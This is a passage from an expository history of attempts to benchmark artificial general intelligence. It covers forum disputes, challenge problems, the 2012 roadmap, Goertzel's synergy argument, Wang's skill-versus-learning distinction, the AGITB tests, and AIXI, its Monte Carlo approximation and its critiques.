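In another exchange, a developer claimed that his private AGI architecture produced programs that wrote other programs faster, better and more cheaply than people could. A sceptic asked whether it could write FizzBuzz from a description in English. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards but prints "Fizz" for multiples of three, "Buzz" for multiples of five and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The sceptic also asked whether the system, if it was restricted to machine learning, could do better on a standard benchmark than random forests, a common method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. If not, the sceptic wrote, the developer should consider avoiding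 such claims, especially as he was unwilling to show his work.

Someone objected that an early AGI might have an alien sort of intelligence and need not understand human language. The developer agreed, adding that an AGI need only be able to become good at a task, given suitable inputs and enough processing power. This is a fair reply to the FizzBuzz test, but not to the random forests test, which requires no English. The sceptic's request also suited its target better than Tintner's had. Johnston had never claimed to have a system that could build dams, whereas this developer said that his already wrote better programs than people did, and the tests were easy ways to check that claim.

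Goertzel had applied a similar standard on his own list. When James Rogers hinted at knowledge he was not free to disclose, Goertzel answered that this made it "not a very interesting topic of conversation". The forum sceptic thought it would take at least twenty years for a machine to write code as well as a human programmer, but language models reached that level sooner on many programming tasks. That mistake does not weaken his request, which concerned what one man's system could already do.

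## Attempts by AGI researchers to agree on tasks and benchmarks

Johnston wrote the Toy Box Problem by himself, but a benchmark is only useful if rival groups accept it. Mainstream AI researchers had looked for shared problems at a panel of the American AI conference in August 1996, before the AGI movement had a name. In *Challenge Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, Selman, Brooks and colleagues (1996) each proposed one or more problems, preferably ones the field had a good chance of solving within five to ten years.

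Bart Selman, who chaired the panel, took Deep Blue as his model. IBM's chess computer had not yet beaten Kasparov in a match, but it had a single clear target and was visibly getting closer. It had also shown that fast brute-force search could beat more sophisticated search guided by heuristics. Selman admitted that many of his colleagues might dislike this lesson but counted it as a benefit of the challenge because it was a tangible result.

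Rodney Brooks of MIT worried more about how such successes affect a field. He argued that an approach that performs moderately well crowds out others that might have gone further, because funders expect steady progress and a new approach may perform worse than the old one for years. Brooks challenged his colleagues to write a program that played chess the way people do, and suggested testing it on Go, where he thought tree search would be useless. He was right about tree search on its own. AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional in 2016, combined it with trained neural networks, but it too could play only one game.

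Nils Nilsson tried to prevent specialisation by leaving the tasks open. He asked for a robot that would work in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. It had to do, or learn to do, any errand people could reasonably expect of a robot with its sensors and arms. Its builders would not know the errands in advance, so they could not program each one. Nilsson's proposal is close to what Tintner later demanded on the AGI mailing list, but it also sets a definite duration. Someone would still have to decide which errands were reasonable.

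### Rohrer's seven criteria

The AGI movement had no agreed target when it held its third conference in 2010. People sometimes asked its members what they were trying to do and how they would know when they had done it. Rohrer, of Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, conceded in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that collectively they didn't yet know. He attributed this to their varied backgrounds, not to a lack of thought, and proposed seven criteria for a good benchmark.

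Rohrer's first criterion was fitness, which means a high score should show that the system has solved the right problem. A company that measures safety by counting reported injuries can get a perfect score by having nobody work. Breadth means the benchmark covers many kinds of task, so that a system can't succeed through knowledge its builders prepared for one of them. Specificity requires a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. The Turing test can't rank two systems that both fail it, so he suggested grading machines against people of different ages, or even against other species.

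The benchmark should also be cheap to run and simple enough to explain to a secondary school graduate, which would help with funders and journalists. It should have range, giving meaningful results for both primitive and superhuman systems. It should also have task focus, scoring what a system does regardless of its methods or how closely it resembles a brain.

These criteria conflict. Covering many tasks costs money and makes a single score hard to justify, because somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose system A scores 90 on reading and 20 on handling objects, while system B scores 50 on both. With equal weights, A wins by 55 to 50. If handling objects counts double, B wins by 50 to 43. A group that builds robots will have good arguments for counting it double.

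Rohrer warned that people tend to favour tests of intelligence at which they, or their own systems, are likely to excel. He therefore thought full agreement too ambitious and preferred several benchmarks, each useful to many researchers. His approach is realistic, but it also allows every group to quote the benchmark on which it does best.

Rohrer anticipated the complaint that a focus on tasks would leave little room for theory. He replied that mathematical work could still contribute if its assumptions did not distort the essential features of the world and its results were "reducible to practice". A universal problem solver that nobody could build with finite resources or run in finite time might be of limited value for a task-based benchmark. He added that building the system is a good way to check the assumptions. In the introduction, he promises a benchmark that meets his criteria,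 but the paper provides only the criteria.

### The roadmap of 2012

A larger group had met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the outcome and has twelve authors, including Goertzel. They began without an agreed starting point or destination for the roadmap. They chose the abilities of a newborn child as the starting point and adopted Nilsson's goal as the destination, a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do for pay.

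They laid out a map of human development between these points. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages, from a baby's movements to a teenager's abstract reasoning, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and tools around them. The group placed test scenarios that participants had submitted before the workshop on the map, without setting an order. Deep learning researchers wanted to start with perception and those who worked with logic wanted to start with language, so any fixed order would have favoured one side.

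The scenarios were as follows:

- A system learns to play unfamiliar video games from the picture, the sound and the score.
- A robot or virtual character takes part in the activities of a preschool.
- A system works through the primary-school reading curriculum and takes the children's tests, which include judging an author's purpose.
- A system turns a story into another form, such as a film sequence, or describes a film in words.
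- A virtual student joins a real high-school class, appearing on a large screen, while software or hidden staff do its seeing and hearing if necessary.
- A robot makes coffee in a stranger's home.

Adams and colleagues mention seven scenarios but give only these six their own headings. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment goal, which appears at the far end of their map.

The coffee scenario comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever manage it. The robot starts at the front door of a house whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's builders. It has to knock or ring, explain why it is there and wait to be invited in. It then finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the occupant's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It should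 also cope with having knocked on the wrong door, and work out that a drip pot can be used without its top but a percolator can't. Adams and colleagues said a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice. They thought the test would be extremely hard to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

They also listed fourteen areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and proposed creating tasks for each area within each scenario. As a rough measure, a system that did well in a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and 90 per cent would mean the goal was close.

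Seven unconnected programs, one for each of half the fourteen areas, might satisfy the middle condition. The group foresaw this and called it the "big switch statement" approach, after the programming instruction that selects one piece of code from many. They answered that many of the areas involve learning, so the separate programs would at least have to learn a great deal. They also quoted a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may be impossible to extend to the rest. This further weakens the percentages as a measure of progress, because a system at 50 per cent might be unable to reach 100.

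Nobody seems to have built or run the scenarios as a set. Adams and colleagues left most of the tasks and all of the detailed scoring for later, and invited others to help. They would have welcomed contests based on the roadmap but doubted that any contest could cover all of it, since the organisers would have to decide which tasks mattered most or came first. Video games came closest to the plan. The Arcade Learning Environment, a separate project from 2013, let programs learn dozens of old Atari games from the screen and the score. But *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) still considered tests of general game playing too specific, because they covered only a few hand-made games.

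The coffee test was never developed beyond a description. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) compared it and similar single-task tests with sets of tasks modelled on intelligence tests. He found that no single-task test had complete rules, that all of them relied on human judges, and that a pass or fail result gives little information about partial progress. He preferred the sets of tasks on all twelve of his criteria. One reason he gave was that their scores correlate with performance on future tests. This correlation is well established for people but may not hold for programs, as Goertzel had already pointed out. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to be good at many other things, whereas the programs that solved such analogies had no other useful abilities.

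### Goertzel's argument from synergy

Goertzel had a more basic doubt about measuring partial progress. In June 2011, between the workshop and the roadmap's publication, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) offered a possible explanation for the lack of good tests. Goertzel and Wigmore observed that, for every proposed test, some AGI researchers thought it captured the heart of the problem and others thought a specialised program could pass it. One of their examples was the coffee test, which Goertzel and his co-authors later described in the roadmap as extremely hard to cheat.

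Their explanation begins with "cognitive synergy", the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on several components that help one another. They imagined a mind with ten essential components that reaches human level with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They then made the stronger assumption that, for any given task, some much simpler system does better than six of the ten components working without the other four. They thought this plausible because they had found with OpenCog that a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone. If both assumptions are true, a specialised program will beat a half-built general mind on any test. They concluded that developers need not worry much about achieving impressive interim results, and that a lack of them may not mean a project is on the wrong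 path.

This would remove most of the evidence outsiders rely on. Suppose a funder thinks a design has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that wrong designs produce weak interim results 99 per cent of the time. If right designs produce weak results only half the time, a weak result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If right designs produce them 95 per cent of the time, as the synergy argument suggests, the chance falls only to 9.6 per cent. The argument also protects every rival design equally, so it gives no reason to prefer OpenCog.

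The most obvious evidence that could still count against a design is a finished system that doesn't work, but it may be hard to say when a system is finished. In the discussion below the post, Goertzel agreed that the same sensitivity exists inside the components and that developers would have to tune the components' settings by experiment, so a disappointing system with all ten components may just need more tuning.

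A designer who lists the components in advance can get evidence earlier. In the example, a mind with six components does hardly anything and a mind with eight does something, so it would be a bad sign if adding the eighth brought no improvement. Goertzel and Wigmore stressed that the example was simplified and that no theorist had drawn up such a list.

A better test would measure how the system's components affect one another. Goertzel returned to the subject in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), which describes learning processes that handle different kinds of memory and help one another overcome combinatorial explosions. An experimenter could count how many possibilities one process examines with and without help from another. If the help made no difference, the claimed synergy would be missing, regardless of what the system could do as a whole. Goertzel hoped that his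 mathematics would eventually help people assess how much synergy a particular design allows. A funder who accepted his argument could reasonably ask for such measurements instead of a demonstration.

By contrast, his conjecture in a talk abstract published by the IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, is almost impossible to refute. He proposed that integrating several learning and memory components in a suitable architecture and environment can yield "robust childlike intelligence", so any one failure could be blamed on an unsuitable architecture or environment.

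The argument is also weaker against tests with many tasks. A simple program may beat an unfinished AGI system at any one task, but nobody can prepare a simple program for each of a thousand secret tasks. On the AGI list, Russell Wallace suggested a test made up of many tasks, and Tim Tyler proposed having a machine generate them. Goertzel replied that the ranking would depend on how the tasks were weighted. That is true, but a system that does better on nearly all of the tasks wins under almost any weighting.

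Goertzel and Wigmore admitted they had proved nothing, and some of the evidence goes against them. They compared an unfinished AGI to a human brain with a third missing, which might not be much use. Tom Michael, a commenter who worked in neuropsychological assessment, liked the comparison because damage to any of several brain areas can impair planning. But he said brain injuries also show that abilities such as self-control divide into parts that can fail separately, which implies that a damaged brain can keep many of its abilities. Language models are a more direct counterexample, because they became useful at a wide range of tasks and beat many specialised programs while most researchers still thought them well short of AGI. Goertzel could answer that language models are not a step towards AGI, but then the argument applies only to designs like his own.

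Another commenter, the AGI researcher Richard Loosemore, said that a coffee-making robot would impress him only if it had a history of learning its skills up to that point. Goertzel objected that a developer could build in the finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually. An examiner who chose what to teach the robot, and when, could largely rule out this trick.

### Wang's distinction between skill and learning

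Wang too thought that tests should examine learning over time. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he writes a system's problem-solving ability at time t as S(t), which he regards as skill, and its rate of change as S′(t), which he regards as closer to intelligence. If one program scores 80 in both January and December, while another goes from 10 to 40, the first has more skill but only the second is learning. Wang argues that people confuse skill with intelligence because humans start life with similar abilities, so the more skilled adult has usually learned faster. Computer programs start with very different abilities, so a high score alone doesn't show how a program reached it.

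On this account, an ordinary program's performance stays flat over time, while a typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off. NARS, the reasoning system Wang designed to cope with too little knowledge and too few resources, should keep improving at a roughly constant rate.

The distinction is good, but the rate is hard to measure because it depends on how much experience the system receives and on the scale of the test. A system that already scores 95 out of 100 has little room to improve. Wang gives no measured curve for NARS. Rohrer's warning also applies, because Wang's definition of intelligence favors what NARS is meant to do.

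Wang also objects that no benchmark can serve the whole field. Some researchers try to copy the brain, while others try to build systems that behave like people, solve hard problems or follow a principle of rationality, and he thinks it meaningless to ask which of the resulting systems is more intelligent. He accepts comparisons between projects with similar aims, and between any two systems on a particular application, provided that people treat the result as a measure of skill. On this view, a benchmark cannot show that NARS is less intelligent than a language model, but Wang cannot claim the reverse either. A funder who only needs a system for a particular job can ignore the dispute and compare skills.

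Wang compares versions of NARS partly by analysing their design. Other things being equal, he considers a version more intelligent if it has a richer internal language, more rules of inference or more senses. *The Evaluation of AGI Systems* (Wang, 2010) had already recommended theoretical analysis of a model's assumptions, alongside comparison with human intelligence. Such analysis can guide a designer, but it won't persuade someone who doubts the theory, because the theory determines which features count as improvements. Wang also wants practical tests, though he thinks each contributes some evidence and none is conclusive.

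### A theory of tasks

Thórisson and colleagues proposed in 2016 that if different projects can't sensibly take the same test, researchers might compare their results on different tests. But AI researchers have no theory of what makes one task similar to another or harder than another, so they don't know how a result in a board game relates to a result in question-answering. Engineers have such a theory for aircraft. When they design one to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic in eight hours, they can vary the wind, the air pressure or the length of the runway and predict what will happen.

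Thórisson and colleagues argued that no standard set of tests could suit every system and also distinguish between every pair of them. They expected any such set to go out of date and to encourage systems specialized for its tests. They wanted a theory that researchers could use to break tasks into parts, build new variants, estimate the time and energy a task requires, and measure any two tasks on common scales. Researchers could then test each system on the tasks it was built for and still compare the results.

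Their outline describes a task in physical terms: a set of variables, rules for how they change, a starting state and a goal. One suggested measure is the share of all possible action sequences that reach the goal, which is the chance of succeeding by acting at random. A task with four steps and three options at each has 81 possible sequences, so if two of them reach the goal, the share is about 2.5 per cent. For two such tasks in a row, the shares are multiplied, giving about 0.06 per cent.

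This measure is exact, but it can differ greatly from how hard a task is to learn. Pressing the left of two buttons fifty times is one of about a thousand trillion possible sequences, yet a small child could learn it in a minute. A useful theory would have to account for the task's repetitiveness. Thórisson and colleagues presented their idea only as a direction to explore, and wrote that work on a full theory had "only just begun".

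### Two proposals of 2025

In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matej Šprogar of the University of Maribor in Slovenia proposed twelve requirements that he believes any human-level general intelligence must meet. He published a test for each, which anyone could run, and called the set the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB). The system being tested receives a stream of ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next string. The tests don't involve language or useful work.

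In one test, patterns of 1s move one place to the right at each step and then stop. After learning several such patterns, the system sees a new one, 0001001000, and has to predict 0000100100. An untrained copy must fail to predict it, which is meant to show that the trained one learned the rule. Other tests check that the system can adapt when a signal that came every seventh step starts to come every eighth, or that it doesn't slow down as its experience grows. A system has to pass all twelve tests. Tests with random inputs run 5,000 times, and the system must succeed every time.

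Šprogar released the software in April 2025, and no independently verified pass has followed. He tried a small neural network that learned continuously from the stream. After a long random history, it could lose the ability to learn even simple two-step sequences, and it did not learn the rule about moving patterns. He then tried to defeat his own tests by combining a neural network with some statistics and a built-in preference for explaining changes as shifts of the whole pattern, adjusting the combination each time it failed. It passed all twelve tests, although he says it is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. A pass is therefore meaningful only if the developers did not know the tests, which is hard to guarantee when they are public.

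Šprogar claims that his twelve requirements are necessary for general intelligence, so a general intelligence that lacked one of them would refute his hypothesis. For example, he requires a system to start without knowledge of its environment, which rules out language models because they learn from text beforehand. If researchers came to agree that some language model was an AGI, that requirement would be wrong. Šprogar calls his hypothesis falsifiable, but he mistakenly says that an unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute it. Such a system would show only that the requirements are not sufficient, which he already accepts.

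In *Improving AGI Evaluation* (2025), John Hawkins of the Pingla Institute in Sydney argues for tests closer to paid work. He borrows his methods from data scientists, who have to show that a model will be reliable before a business uses it. His main concern is that a system may have seen the answers during training, so he suggests training it only on material from before a certain date and asking it to match something that people produced later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined the work of several earlier researchers and required no experiments. A system trained only on material from before that paper would have to come up with something equivalent.

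He also suggests removing a subject from all the training text in one language and asking the system to write a textbook on it in that language. In a third test, a simulated office worker follows a manual whose rules occasionally conflict, and has to notice when to ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. Each task comes in three versions, which differ in how much the instructions reveal. In the hardest version of the office task, the only instruction is to process the inbox according to the manual.

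Hawkins reports no results. The Bitcoin test would be expensive, since it requires training a large model from scratch on older text, and judges would have to decide what counts as equivalent. Supplying the earlier papers also gives the system a strong hint about which ideas to combine. But the test guards against memorisation better than AGITB guards against systems built to pass it, and people outside the field would recognise passing it as an achievement.

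Google DeepMind was still looking for a common measure in March 2026, when Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a framework and a public competition to create tests for it. The accompanying paper, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, criticizes existing benchmarks for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Like the 2012 roadmap, the framework began with a list of human abilities and left the tests to be written later. Inviting outsiders to write the tests reduces the conflict of interest that Rohrer described, although a company with its own systems to promote still chose the list.

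## AIXI and the Gödel machine: ideal agents and the request for working systems

Rohrer warned in 2010 that a universal problem solver was of limited value for a benchmark if nobody could build it. Marcus Hutter had published such a solver, AIXI, in 2000 and described it in full in a 2005 book. Critics could question AIXI more precisely than most theories of general intelligence, because Hutter defined it exactly enough for them to identify what any working version leaves out.

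### The formula

AIXI describes an agent that acts in turns. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible. It knows nothing about its environment in advance except that some program could compute the environment's responses. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give this rule for its action at turn t:

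a(t) = arg max<sub>a(t)</sub> Σ<sub>o(t)r(t)</sub> … max<sub>a(t+m)</sub> Σ<sub>o(t+m)r(t+m)</sub> [r(t) + … + r(t+m)] Σ<sub>q : U(q, a(1)…a(t+m)) = o(1)r(1)…o(t+m)r(t+m)</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the reference machine, a fixed computer that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions a, prints the observations o and rewards r received so far, followed by one possible future. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. This is Solomonoff's method of prediction, extended to an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

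The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present turn to m turns ahead. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs describe how the agent plans. It averages over everything that might happen at each of the environment's turns and assumes that it will take the best available action at each of its own. It then carries out the first action of the best plan.

Suppose an agent has a left and a right button. It has pressed left several times and received a reward of 1 each time. Infinitely many programs fit this history, but imagine there are only two. In the shorter program, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives nothing. In the other, which is two bits longer, left gives 1 and right gives 3. The two extra bits divide the longer program's weight by four, so the agent assigns a probability of 80 per cent to the shorter program and 20 per cent to the longer one.

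If one press remains, pressing left earns 1 and pressing right earns an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent presses left. If three presses remain, it should try right first. If the shorter program is true, the agent earns nothing from the first press and 2 from the others. If the longer program is true, it earns 9. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, compared with 3 for staying on the left. AIXI therefore explores without a separate instruction to do so, provided it has enough time left to use what it learns.

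Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI is incomputable because it would have to find every program that fits its history. Planning also runs into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. A small maze with four actions and sixteen possible observations has 64 combinations per turn and about 281 trillion over eight turns, even ignoring rewards. Veness and colleagues accept that AIXI is "by no means an algorithmic solution" and compare it to minimax, the rule that defines perfect play in chess.

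### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", worked with Hutter on a measure of intelligence based on the same ideas. They took intelligence to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in 2007 they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all computable environments, and success in simple ones counts for much more. Suppose one environment takes three bits to describe and another takes five. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second gets 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. An agent with those rewards swapped gets about 0.041.

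AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure because it maximises expected reward using the same weights as the measure. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is incomputable, as AIXI is. The measure also ignores computation time, so it can rank an agent as the most intelligent possible even if that agent would never finish computing an answer.

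### A request for something useful

In 2010 a commenter on a web forum objected to this consequence, writing that definitions like Legg and Hutter's lead people to say, "I've developed the maximally intelligent being, but it's completely useless." The commenter argued that if intelligence is useful and the maximum of it is useless, somebody must have made a mistake, and asked, "Can you identify any working, useful system based on AIXI?"

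A defender replied that universal intelligence was "not a bug, it is a feature", that the critic had no source for calling AIXI useless, and that AIXI was "a self-confessed abstract model". The defender did not name a system in any of these replies. The critic had also wrongly claimed that AIXI was mainly about predicting sequences rather than making decisions, and apologised after reading Hutter's description of it. The critic's remaining complaint was more precise, that nobody had code that used AIXI on an actual problem and did better than existing methods.

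The defender admitted that AIXI had "some marketing issues". Hutter had described AIXItl, a computable version, as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and program length. On every turn, AIXItl runs all programs up to a fixed length for a fixed time and follows the one with the best provable prospects. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs shorter than 100 bits, so AIXItl is computable only in a technical sense.

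The supposed contradiction comes from calling a formula a "being". Minimax is a formula that defines perfect chess. It can't play by itself, but people have built strong chess programs by approximating it. The critic is therefore asking whether anyone had done the same for AIXI. By then Veness, Hutter and three others had circulated a preprint (2009) claiming that they had, though nobody in the exchange mentioned it.

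### Replacing the incomputable parts

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the set of all programs with a set of prediction trees. It turns every action, observation and reward into bits, and a prediction tree uses the most recent bits to give a probability for the next one. For example, one tree might predict a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00.

The system learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones, the tree estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). After one zero and three ones, this gives 3.5/5, or 0.7. For a context that has not occurred before, it gives one half.

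A data compression method called context tree weighting (the CTW in the name) averages the predictions of every tree up to a maximum depth, so nobody has to choose the right one. It gives smaller trees more weight. The number of trees is enormous, but they share so many branches that the method can compute the exact average by updating one node per level. Veness and colleagues thus kept AIXI's preference for simplicity, but measured simplicity by the size of a tree rather than the length of a program.

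The system plans with Monte Carlo tree search (the MC), which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. Each simulation follows the most promising branch of a search tree, adds a new position at its end, and then plays random moves up to a fixed horizon. The prediction trees supply the environment's responses. The system then uses the resulting reward to update the averages along the branch. After, say, 500 simulations, it takes the action with the highest average.

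To avoid giving up on an action after a few unlucky samples, the search also ranks each action by its average reward plus a bonus of C√(log T / n), where T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that tried the action, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1, and 90 of 100 simulations tried one action, averaging 0.6, while the other 10 tried a second action, averaging 0.4. The bonuses are about 0.23 and 0.68, so the search tries the second action next.

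Both replacements limit the system. With more simulations, its plans approach the best plan according to its trees, which is not AIXI's plan. A pattern that a short program could express may need an enormous tree, or may depend on events too far back for any tree of the permitted depth. In the Pac-Man experiment, each turn took 26 bits and the trees had a depth of 96, so the agent's predictions depended on roughly the last four turns.

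The system also lost AIXI's natural way of exploring, because its planning horizon was too short to show the benefits. Veness and colleagues instead made it act at random some of the time. In Pac-Man, nearly every move was random at first, and about 37 per cent were still random after 100,000 turns.

### Games and mazes

Veness and colleagues tested the system on eight small tasks without telling it the rules. Many of the tasks were standard problems in research on agents with incomplete information. The table gives the experience and thinking time the system needed to play at or near the best possible level, and its average reward per turn. It also gives the reward when they replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which averages random continuations of each action without building a tree.

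| Task | What the agent has to do | Turns of experience | Seconds per move | Reward | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Find one of four cells without seeing its own position | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese while seeing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, then open the other | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
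| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen sitting down and stand up to open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach a corner without seeing its own position | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Play against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit a predictable habit of the opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

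One of the subtler tasks is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it and then play paper. Scissors does as well on average as any other move against a random choice, and losing to rock makes the opponent's next move predictable. The system had to plan a move ahead to choose scissors for this reason. It scored 0.25 per round, which is the average for the best strategy.

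The tree search made little or no difference on most of the other tasks. Veness and colleagues suggest that these tasks depended more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the agent had to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order, and the simpler planner lost reward on average. The tests therefore provide more evidence about the system's ability to learn than about its ability to plan.

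Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two rivals, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree builds a compact set of states from its history and splits a state when a statistical test finds a difference in future reward. Active-LZ makes predictions using a compression method from the same family as the one used in ZIP files. In graphs of average reward against experience, MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not run tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time. U-Tree did well on most tasks but became too slow for long runs. The comparison is respectable, but Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree because no public reference program existed. They tried to tune it fairly for each task.

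They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>60</sup> states, in which the agent could see only what was in its line of sight but could also smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score for this version, and the paper reports no results on it for either rival.

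Veness and colleagues claimed to have shown for the first time that a practical agent could be built from the theory of AIXI. The claim seems fair if "practical" means that the agent runs on an ordinary workstation. They acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to expect the system to cope with real images or sound. Their mathematical guarantees cover only environments in which the rules stay fixed, a limited stretch of history determines what happens next, and no mistake is permanent. They also wrote that part of the argument "isn't completely rigorous".

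Hutter (2012) was less restrained a year later. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he called the system a practical breakthrough, "finally muting earlier critique that UAI is only a theory" (UAI, universal artificial intelligence, is his name for the whole theory). He stressed that the same agent had adapted to a range of environments without any knowledge of them. This is a little generous, because people had chosen the tree depth, planning horizon and rate of random moves separately for each task. The horizon, for example, was two turns in Kuhn poker and twelve in the grid.

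The paper meets about half of the forum critic's request. It describes a working system that was competitive with existing methods, so the theory was reducible to practice in Rohrer's sense. But a program that takes half a million turns to master tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has no practical use.

It is also hard to say how much AIXI contributed. Context tree weighting dates from 1995, and programs were already using this kind of tree search to play Go in 2006. AIXI provided a reason to combine them and a standard for judging the combination. Hutter argues that a top-down theory should work this way, starting from a general principle and deriving approximations, while other researchers work upwards from particular algorithms. He compares his theory to string theory as a candidate for unifying its field. The comparison doesn't help him answer the charge of impracticality, because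 physicists have long made the same complaint about string theory.

### A prize for compression

By then Hutter had also offered critics a contest that anyone could enter. The Hutter Prize, which he launched in 2006 and enlarged in 2020, rewards compressing a one-billion-byte sample of English Wikipedia without losing any of it. The size of the decompression program counts too, so hiding the text inside it doesn't help. An entry must run on one processor core with limited memory in roughly two days, and it earns about €5,000 from a €500,000 fund for each per cent by which it improves the record. In 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the sample to about 110.8 million bytes, or 11 per cent of its original size.

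The contest follows from the theory because good prediction allows good compression. An ideal code uses −log<sub>2</sub>(p) bits for a symbol that the program gave probability p. The correct next letter takes one bit if the program gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9. To predict an encyclopedia well, a program has to learn grammar and some facts, and Hutter regards this as a step towards intelligence.

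The prize is an excellent benchmark in one respect, because file size is beyond dispute. It is weaker as evidence for AIXI, because the winning programs mix the predictions of many specialised models that people designed and tuned for text, and they do not act in an environment. The rules also exclude large language models, which predict text much better but are many times larger than the sample. A company that wanted to store Wikipedia cheaply would be unlikely to accept two days of decompression to save a few more megabytes.

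### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging criticism of AIXI came from within its own research programme. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined the effects of changing the reference machine U and described their results as "entirely negative".

The choice of universal machine matters little for pure prediction, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, and switching machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad initial belief can prevent it from ever collecting the evidence against that belief.

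In the two-button example, suppose that on another machine there is a very short program in which left pays 1 but pressing right ends all rewards forever. This program gets 90 per cent of the weight, and the original two get 8 and 2 per cent. If three presses remain, trying right first earns 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 0.34 on average, against 3 for staying on the left. With n presses left, trying right first earns less than 0.14n on average, while staying on the left earns n, so having more time doesn't help. Left also pays 1 in all three programs, so pressing it never gives the agent any reason to doubt that right ends all rewards.

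Leike and Hutter call this kind of weighting a dogmatic prior, and prove that one exists for any computable pattern of behaviour. Under this prior, AIXI follows the pattern as long as the expected reward stays above a threshold, which can be set arbitrarily low. For example, an agent rewarded for predicting bits might get only a third of them right, even though guessing at random would get half right. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which all behaviour is equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime.

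These results carry over to the Legg–Hutter measure. On a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum, and AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another. Anyone who wants to rank real systems by the measure would therefore first have to defend a choice of reference machine, a difficulty much like choosing the weights in a benchmark.

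Hutter had also proved that AIXI was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that treats both the same until their actions first differ, and then rewards only one of them. Either agent can be the one rewarded, so each does better than the other in some environment. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent, even one that always takes the same action.

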